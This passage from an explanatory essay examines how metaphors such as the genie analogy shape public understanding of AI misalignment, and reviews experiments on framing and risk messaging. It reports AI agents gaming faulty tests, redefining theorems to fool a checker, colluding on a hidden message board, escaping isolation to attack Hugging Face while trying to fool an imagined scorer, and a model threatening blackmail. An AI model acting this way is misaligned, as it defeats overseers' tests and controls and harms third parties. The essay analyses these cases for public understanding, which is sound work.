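Researchers running a similar study on AI could face the same dispute over how to classify answers. For example, "more human oversight" could fit several explanations of why an AI system misbehaves, so they would need to find out beforehand which remedies people connect with which explanation.

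Changing a few words may also be a weak test of what metaphors can do. In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, a meta-analysis of political persuasion, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) distinguish metaphors that work through individual words from those that work through an underlying concept. They point out that earlier reviews had concentrated on individual words.

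### Describing AI in human terms

Critics have long objected to describing an AI system as something that "thinks", "understands" or "hallucinates", because readers may then believe it has abilities or experiences it doesn't have. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes what people believe.

The researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific between January and May 2026. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles, with a short test after each article, and then answered questions again. The final sample was the 815 people who got at least seven of the nine test questions right.

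Four of the five groups read a neutral explanation of either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version with humanlike language and one without, and tried to keep the meaning the same. They changed verbs that people associate with human activity and sentences that presented the AI system as acting by itself. For instance, they wrote in the humanlike version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

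The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The questions produced 13 outcomes, one of which was an average of six others.

An ordinary significance test can't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for each outcome. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the first was that humanlike language makes no difference, and the second was that it makes some difference, typically up to about half a point on a five-point scale. A Bayes factor of 7 for no difference means that the results were seven times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and a factor above 10 is strong, while anything between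 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2, including 7.1 for losing control of AI and 7.3 for how much people blamed the AI system itself. The evidence was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which humanlike or trust-related wording did not affect judgements of AI products overall.

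The evidence is weaker for language models alone, which matter most for explaining misalignment. It favoured no difference on seven outcomes but was inconclusive on losing control, with a Bayes factor of 1.9. That factor fell to 1.1 when the researchers assumed any effect would be half as large. The experiment therefore counts against a substantial immediate effect but provides much less evidence about a small one. Hou and colleagues accept that the effect could be larger if people read such language for years.

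Participants' existing experience with chatbots may also have limited the effect of replacing "thinks" with "processes" in a few pages of text. About 89% of them had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and many chatbots refer to themselves as "I".

Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. A language model counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions, and the researchers checked a sample of the counts by hand. Among people who read about language models, the results gave strong evidence (a factor of 18) that humanlike articles did not lead to more of these phrases than the other version did.

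### The articles about AI risk

The fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI. One came from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and another from a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google and was warning about the technology. The third described experiments by Anthropic in which its model Claude, in a simulated company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

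People became more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of 37). The evidence on whether their views about losing control of AI changed was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its own earlier answers, and the questions for some outcomes were different the second time. The table shows each group's average change in points on a five-point scale. A plus sign means more agreement that humans could lose control, more confidence in testing, or a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

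| Articles read | Losing control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, not humanlike | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, not humanlike | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| AI risks | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Agreement that humans could lose control fell in every group, probably because the second set of statements was harder to accept. Before reading, people judged mild claims, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell least in the group that read about AI risks. Hou and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and asked every group the same questions, so this suggests that those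 articles raised concern about losing control and that the change of questions hid the effect. They did not test this comparison.

The other two results look stronger. The questions about safety testing also changed, but confidence rose slightly in the four groups that read neutral articles and fell only among people who read about risks. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so a change of wording can't explain that result.

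The subject of the neutral articles also seems to have mattered more than their language. Agreement about losing control fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. The gap between humanlike and other language was 0.12 points for articles on language models and 0.06 for those on recommendation systems.

Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's content than to whether its language is humanlike. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment can't show which part of the content mattered, because the articles on risk combined arguments, a famous scientist's warning and a vivid example of blackmail. Those articles also kept their humanlike language. The researchers didn't measure understanding either. The test after each article checked only whether people had read it, with questions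 such as what Claude had threatened to do.

### Changing the words or the explanation

Replacing "the model answers" with "the model outputs an answer" doesn't change the explanation. Both versions of Hou and colleagues' articles described the same training and abilities, so a reader could make the same predictions from either. But comparing electricity to a crowd instead of water does change the explanation. The reader thinks of a resistor as a gate rather than an obstacle, and gives a different answer about the circuit.

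The crime metaphors fall somewhere in between. They differ by only one word, but that word presents crime as something to hunt or something to cure. People also needed these metaphors less than the electricity analogies. Steen and colleagues suggest that people may already understand crime well enough without a metaphor. Few people understand how an AI system acquires a goal that nobody gave it, so an analogy might have more influence there.

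A coding assistant that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass can be compared to a new employee who has misread the brief, or to a school that the government judges only on exam results, where teachers end up drilling pupils for the exam. The employee analogy suggests clearer instructions as the remedy, while the school analogy suggests changing what gets rewarded. A writer could remove every humanlike verb from both versions without changing either remedy. To test how the two analogies differ in their effects, researchers would have to ask people to choose a remedy or predict what the assistant will do next. Hou and colleagues' questions about blame, jobs and control were not designed to test this.

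Their result therefore doesn't show that the choice of analogy is unimportant, but there is also no good evidence that it matters for AI. The electricity study analysed only 33 people in its two experiments, one of its two main predictions failed in the second experiment, and none of the participants were reasoning about AI.

A single humanlike word can also change the explanation of an AI system's behaviour if it supplies a motive, as "wanted" does in "the assistant wanted to hide the log". Hou and colleagues' neutral articles described little misbehaviour that a motive could explain, so their experiment is a poor guide to stories in which an AI system does harm. The supposed cause of the harm matters most in those stories, and in the genie analogy that cause is a badly worded wish.

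## The genie analogy compared with how AI systems go wrong

In genie stories, the wording of a wish leads to disaster. King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold, and this happens to his bread, wine and daughter. Tithonus's lover asks that he live forever but forgets to ask for youth, and he withers. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the house. People who warn about AI have told such stories for almost two decades. Many of these people were making an argument about values, but a newcomer could easily take the stories as advice to word instructions carefully.

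### From the Outcome Pump to the paperclip maximiser

One of the best-known versions, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), replaces the talking genie with an "Outcome Pump", a device that has no mind and takes no instructions in English. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. For example, if time resets after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, the final result of a fair coin flip is 99 times as likely to be tails as heads.

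In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. As a safeguard, the Pump also has a Regret Button, and it makes any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely. But a burning beam crushes you before you can reach the button, so you never press it.

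Yudkowsky concludes that no list of exceptions would be long enough, because people care about too many things: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He describes three kinds of genie: one that shares your values, so careful wording is unnecessary; one for which no wish is safe, however carefully worded; and one that isn't very powerful or intelligent. In May 2024 he added a note complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as claiming that a superintelligent AI would struggle to understand human values. He says the essay is about how complex those values are, which matters for the goals developers would have to give an AI system.

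In the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so, and humanity dies out. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* explains the two claims behind it. The first is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The second is that an intelligent agent will try to survive, improve itself and gain resources if this helps it reach its goal. The story of Midas has no equivalent of the second claim, because his golden touch doesn't seek power or resist removal.

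The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the article, doubts the first claim. She argues that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and social surroundings, and she finds it implausible that a machine could surpass humans at every mental task and still lack common sense. The same objection applies to a genie powerful enough to grant a wish but unable to understand it.

People explaining AI kept using the older stories. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, illustrated misalignment with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse plays the sorcerer's apprentice. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) reports that Soares called the flooding broom "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The YouTube channel Rational Animations turned Yudkowsky's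 essay into a cartoon, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, uses Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice, genies that take wishes literally and some golems to illustrate "outer misalignment", in which developers give a system the wrong objective. The site adds in a footnote that language models appear to understand what people intend, which some people think makes this kind of failure less likely. It also advises readers to treat such stories as illustrations rather than arguments.

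### Raghavan and Schneier's defence

Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier make the fullest recent case for the analogy in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026). They point out that Midas's wish went wrong because he could not list every limit on it in advance, not because the gods cheated him. Anyone who gives a task to an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as sending email or buying things) has the same problem.

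They don't think better wording would solve the problem. Their companion piece, *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, repeats a joke from a 1987 book on AI in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. Every request leaves almost everything unsaid, and people understand each other because a reasonable listener fills in the rest.

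Raghavan and Schneier describe two ways for an AI agent to behave like a genie. A "Dionysus" genie misreads the request, such as by buying a coffee plantation when asked for a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but disregards everything else, such as by breaking into an airline's database when asked to book a seat on a sold-out flight. An agent can fail in both ways on the same task. Raghavan and Schneier exclude plain errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

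They propose measuring this behaviour with a "genie coefficient", named after the Gini coefficient of inequality. It would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They give no formula, but they describe how a test could work:

- Researchers put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it can misuse and tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks can't be done honestly at all.
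- They score the two kinds of genie behaviour separately and together, going by the agent's worst behaviour and weighting each failure by the harm it would do.
- They run the same model with more and less freedom to act, to learn which limits keep it in line.
- They also measure whether the agent gets the job done, since an agent that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

The golem half of the defence is stronger because it doesn't require the AI system to misunderstand anything. It also fits some real incidents. Raghavan and Schneier mention an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Their claim that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills" is harder to defend, because an agent could know that the other gym members would object and still cancel their reservations.

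### How training shapes behaviour

A genie story usually starts with the wish, but a language model goes through a long training process before users ask it for anything. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. They then have it attempt tasks, and people or automatic checks score the attempts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. When a user makes a request, the response depends on the tendencies that training produced.

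Suppose a model attempts a programming task 100 times, but one test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass. In 95 attempts, the model tries to solve the task honestly and fails. In the other five, it uses a trick to pass the test. Only those five earn a reward, so training makes the trick more likely, even if the request clearly asked for an honest solution.

A defender of the genie analogy could reply that the reward is the wish and the developers worded it badly. This reply fits some cases. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network, rewarding speed and penalising collisions with the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards.

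But a system can also learn the wrong thing from a good reward. The agent described earlier earned its reward for collecting the coin, as its designers wanted, but it learned to go to the coin's usual place instead. They could have prevented this by moving the coin during training, without changing the reward.

Training can also spread a habit well beyond the task that rewarded it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a 2025 Anthropic finding that models that discovered how to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

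*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a weblog post, quotes the researchers on a way to prevent this. They added one line to the training instructions telling the model that this kind of cheating was acceptable. They suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the line broke the association. The post's author thinks a problem that needs such a trick has no real fix. The line worked by changing what the model learned from cheating, rather than by making the task clearer.

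The table compares the usual genie story with present AI systems.

| | Genie | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | One spoken wish | Training, followed by instructions from developers and users and anything else the system reads while working |
| Whether it understands the intent | Often not, or it understands and ignores it | Usually, for ordinary requests |
| Where the failure arises | Between the wording of the wish and its meaning | In what training rewarded, in flawed tests, or in what the system reads and has access to |
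| What remedy this suggests | A more careful wish, or none | Better rewards and tests, more varied training, limits on access, and monitoring |

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

"The genie didn't do what I meant" can mean that the genie misunderstood, or that it understood and did something else. The difference became important once language models could follow instructions well.

Barnett argued in October 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and that it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at anything like the broom's task. He thought MIRI had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value and to get an AI system to pursue it, and that MIRI should become more optimistic because specifying values was turning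 out to be easier.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave the usual reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. An AI system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant. But its goal would come from what they had programmed earlier, when they understood human values less well than the finished system does. Learning that they had meant something else would give it no reason to change that goal. Barnett points out that this genie obeys the exact objective it received and ignores the intention behind it.

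The two sides agree on more than the slogans suggest:

1. *People can't write down everything they value.* Both sides accept this. Barnett takes it to mean that AI systems have to learn human values from data, which he thinks language models do quite well.
2. *A very capable AI system would understand what people mean.* Both sides accept this too. Barnett says explicitly that MIRI never claimed otherwise, and Yudkowsky says he has not doubted it since 1996. But a colleague of Yudkowsky's concedes that the two of them did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early.
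3. *A system that understands human values is easier to align with them.* This is the main disagreement. For Barnett, GPT-4 is close to providing a usable measure of good and bad outcomes, because people can ask it and get an answer. One critic replies that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others answer that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a language model's knowledge of human values is already inside the system that makes the decision.
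4. *Good behaviour today is evidence about more powerful systems.* Barnett thinks it is some evidence, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the problem is solved. One reply from the MIRI side counts the central role of language models as a small reason for hope, and the fact that nobody can easily see how such systems work as a much larger reason for concern.

Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, takes a middle position. He agrees that a system can know what "honesty" means without being honest. But language models learn such concepts early in training, which he thinks makes the concepts more likely to shape what the models pursue. Human evolution was different, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that could shape their goals. He also complains that people who count strange behaviour as evidence of danger often fail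 to count good behaviour as evidence of safety. Even so, he thinks the motives of current systems may be quite alien.

The second point has the most immediate consequences for people writing for the public, because a story about an AI system that fails because it misunderstood a request describes a problem that has become less common. The third point is still open, and the best evidence on it comes from systems that break rules they have clearly understood.

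### Agents that break a stated rule

In METR's tests, described earlier, models went on cheating when the prompt asked them not to, which suggests that clear instructions are not enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents can also see one another's work, using 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task.

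A genie that followed its instructions to the letter would have written "ABORT". Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated instead. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code. An automatic process labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

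Neither the rule nor the models' training can explain the difference, because both were the same in every condition. Vaid considers two explanations. The agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, or they may simply have learned a working method from the teammate's code.

The evidence supports both. When Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. One sentence could also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

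A well-worded, well-timed warning could also reduce cheating. In one experiment without labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest teammate also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. In another, the warning came after the cheat had been accepted in the record, and 82% cheated. Wording can therefore make a difference, but the original instruction was only one of several messages the agents responded to at once.

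Models also differed greatly. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments have limits. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit also seemed to depend on what the agent had just read. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it was only slightly more likely to cheat (39% versus 32%).

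Cheating can also spread without a planted example. In September 2026, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* described agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text, and the automatic checker accepted the proof. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library while looking for good techniques. According to tbreak, a technology site, the trick helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

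The agent exploited a checker that relied only on the theorem's wording, much as a person exploits a loophole in a contract. The redefined theorem looks like a genie's work because it kept the same wording with a different meaning, but the literal reading was the checker's, not the agent's. Vaid's faulty tests were exploited in the same way, because they accepted any code that gave the expected answer.

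### Loopholes and misunderstandings

Suppose parents tell their teenager to be home by midnight, and she comes in at 11:55 and goes out again at 12:05. She has to know what they meant in order to find a reading that suits her better. Psychologists who study loopholes call this intentional misunderstanding, which differs from both an honest mistake and open disobedience.

Clearer wording helps when someone honestly misunderstands an instruction. When someone is exploiting a loophole, adding rules may only create more loopholes, but saying "you know what I mean" can work because it makes it harder to keep pretending to misunderstand. Neither approach helps when someone is willing to break the rule openly.

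AI systems don't closely match any of these. The Roomba that drove backwards could not understand what its owner meant, so it wasn't pretending to misunderstand, and telling it "You know what I mean" would not have helped. A language model can work out what people mean, and Vaid's agents did respond to a reminder from a teammate. But the loophole they exploited was in the test, not in their instructions, which explicitly ruled out what they did. The teenager is therefore a better comparison than a confused genie, but it could make people imagine a resentful or selfish motive, and these experiments give no evidence of one.

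### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Raghavan and Schneier tell this as a genie story in which OpenAI asked an unreleased model to attempt a hacking test, and the model escaped from its isolated environment and hacked into another company to steal the answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents collaborating on a secret message board.

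Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a more detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. In general terms, it happened like this:

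1. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. The authors of the test estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking in.
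3. They had also read a paper about the test, and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would read their records to check how they had got the codes. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have had a perfect score just by submitting the codes.
4. Hundreds of agents then worked on fooling this imagined scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked, and the attack grew out of their search.

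The agents had little reason to steal answers they could already calculate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seems to have been learning how the scorer worked.

The instructions stated that only the specified weakness counted, and the agents discussed this limit at length while trying to get around it, so unclear wording does not explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, and Wijk and colleagues quote its reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious.

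The outcome doesn't match a genie story either. Raghavan and Schneier write that the AI completed the task it was given, but most of the agents on the board stopped running before finishing their plans, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Some agents had even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a genie bound to a single wish would be unlikely to do.

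This account's claims about motives rest largely on the agents' written reasoning, which Vaid notes can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators write that they disclosed any important removals.

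The incident is good evidence that a badly worded wish did not cause this behaviour, but the investigation did not cover how training had produced it. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board.

### Mistaken conclusions the analogy may invite

No published experiment appears to have tested the genie analogy on lay readers, so the following are predictions about what they might wrongly conclude from it. These predictions rest mainly on the theory, described earlier, that people assume the causes in a familiar story also apply to whatever the story is used to explain.

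- *Better wording is the cure.* Midas would have been fine if he had asked for a touch that he could switch off. Readers may expect AI companies to solve misalignment by writing better instructions, and users to avoid it by choosing their words carefully. Yudkowsky, Raghavan and Schneier all reject this conclusion, but a reader who remembers only the story won't know that.
- *The AI is stupid.* A broom that keeps pouring water into a flooded room doesn't seem very bright. Readers may conclude that smarter systems will be safer, or that they can trust a chatbot once it has shown that it understands them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their instructions well enough to discuss ways around them.
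- *The AI is malicious.* Many genies in fiction are tricksters who enjoy the wisher's regret. Readers who picture one may look for signs of spite, and relax when a system is friendly and eager to please. AISafety.info reports a similar worry among experts about *The Terminator*, whose AI comes across as malicious rather than indifferent.
- *The person who made the wish is to blame.* Midas is greedy, and Raghavan and Schneier read all these stories as warnings about hubris. Readers might therefore blame the gym member whose agent cancelled other people's places, and overlook the company that built it. Raghavan and Schneier take the opposite view, that when an agent betrays the reasonable meaning of a request, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's.
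- *There is only one genie.* The stories have one wisher and one servant, so they give readers no reason to expect a failure that spreads from one system to another.

The second and third predictions conflict, so the same reader is unlikely to draw both conclusions. All five conclusions could also be rare. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, Americans who compared AI to a genie mostly meant that it could do seemingly magical things. Many readers may conclude from the story only that powerful tools need care, which is true.

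A writer who wants to keep the enchanted broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" could change what goes wrong. Suppose the sorcerer trains a hundred brooms and rewards each one whenever the gauge on its cistern reads "full". A few brooms discover that they can jam the gauge, and the others copy them. The sorcerer's instructions are clear, and adding more would not stop the brooms from being rewarded for jamming the gauge. Like the original, this version has not been tested to see whether it improves readers' understanding of misalignment.

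## Experiments and message tests on AI risk

Researchers have tested several ways of warning people about AI, including news headlines, short articles, statements by fictional politicians and one-line campaign messages. Much of this work bears on a dispute among campaigners over whether to warn people about human extinction or about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs. Nobody has tested the story of the jammed gauge.

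### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

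Some participants saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of the article. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The label "capability" is slightly misleading, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

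Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in June, and on it the increase in capability was 0.31. That is a smaller share of the scale, and it could be due to chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test. They therefore adjusted for the number of tests, which raised the p-value for this result from 0.04 to 0.25. The two results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

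If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
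| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes went in the direction the critics predicted, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% confidence interval for the June impact result at about −0.2 to 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

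In February, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. This increase was almost two-thirds as large as the increase in their rating for catastrophe. The headlines may have made AI seem more dangerous in general, but because the control group read nothing, the experiments can't separate this effect from that of the word "extinction".

The experiments also test only one kind of distraction, which is whether extinction warnings change how readers rate risks such as bias or misinformation. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could give high ratings to all of them. A newspaper editor with one front page, or a legislator with time for one AI bill, has to choose. Extinction warnings might therefore crowd out other subjects in news coverage and legislation even if readers' ratings stay the same.

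The five headlines Hoes and Gilardi used have no characters and no chain of causes, so the results are evidence about a frame and show little about whether a narrative or an explanation of misalignment would have the same effect. They also asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact.

### Articles about benefits and risks

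*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that combined one-sentence messages with pictures of real or fictional AI. The negative sentence included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 59% among those who read a positive sentence, and 58% among those who read neither.

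Longer, more detailed messages seem to have a larger effect. In May 2024, a survey experiment funded by Georgia State University showed Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The other covered the same subjects but warned of harms such as surveillance and students never learning to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

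Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The article on benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered them by 0.80. Support for further development rose by 0.24 after the benefits article and fell by 0.67 after the risks article. The researchers report the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.

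The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, less than a third of the change in support for AI itself. People who turn against a technology don't necessarily want the government to manage it. The article on benefits had no detectable effect on support for regulation. Reading about risks also made people somewhat more likely to think that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI applications (0.31 points) and less trusting of science to solve problems (0.22 points).

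The way the researchers removed inattentive people could have biased these results. They ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so impatient people remained only in that group. The final control group had 1,330 people, compared with 829 in the benefits group and 877 in the risks group, though the researchers may have planned unequal groups. If impatient people have different opinions about AI, some of the apparent effect comes from removing them rather than from the articles. The difference between the benefits and risks groups is safer evidence because the same rule applied to both.

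The articles combined many arguments, so we can't tell which ones had an effect. Misalignment was not among the listed subjects. The experiment shows that a page of bad news can change attitudes to AI, much as Hou and colleagues found with their risk articles. It doesn't show whether the page has to explain anything to have this effect.

### Fear and hope

A master's student at the University of Oxford compared fear appeals, which try to persuade people by frightening them, with hopeful messages in an experiment on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article, and a fourth served as a control. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because the systems got out of control. The fear article described only the dangers. The hope article gave more space to promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed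 article moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the fear article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The experiment can't show whether readers' estimates became more accurate or less.

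The results for policy depended on the policy:

- *A regulator.* Participants said whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was higher after all three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance.
- *A six-month pause.* Participants also gave their view of a temporary halt to some AI development. Here the fear article had the strongest effect, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less.

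Fear may have increased support for a pause, but the evidence that hope increased support for a regulator is weak. People who felt more afraid also supported the regulator more, so the hopeful article's effect doesn't seem to have come from hope. Readers also found that article more credible, and it made them think that regulation would work, which may explain its effect. A frightening article might have done as well if it had explained what the regulator would do and why that would reduce the danger.

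That is still a guess, because the student randomized which article people read, but not their emotions or their beliefs about regulation. People who already trusted the government may have found regulation more promising whatever they read. The student also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference in the writing could explain the results. The student describes the work as highly imperfect and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

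Both the fear article and the hope article made people slightly more willing to read about AI risks or bring them up in conversation. People who felt more fear or hope also reported stronger intentions to do so. Few other findings here concern what people might do next, and the student measured only what people said they would do.

When a reader asked about further research, the student suggested comparing ways to convey misalignment, such as analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios. That would match the choice an explainer faces much more closely than comparing two moods does.

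### A story with a victim, and a child who hires a manager

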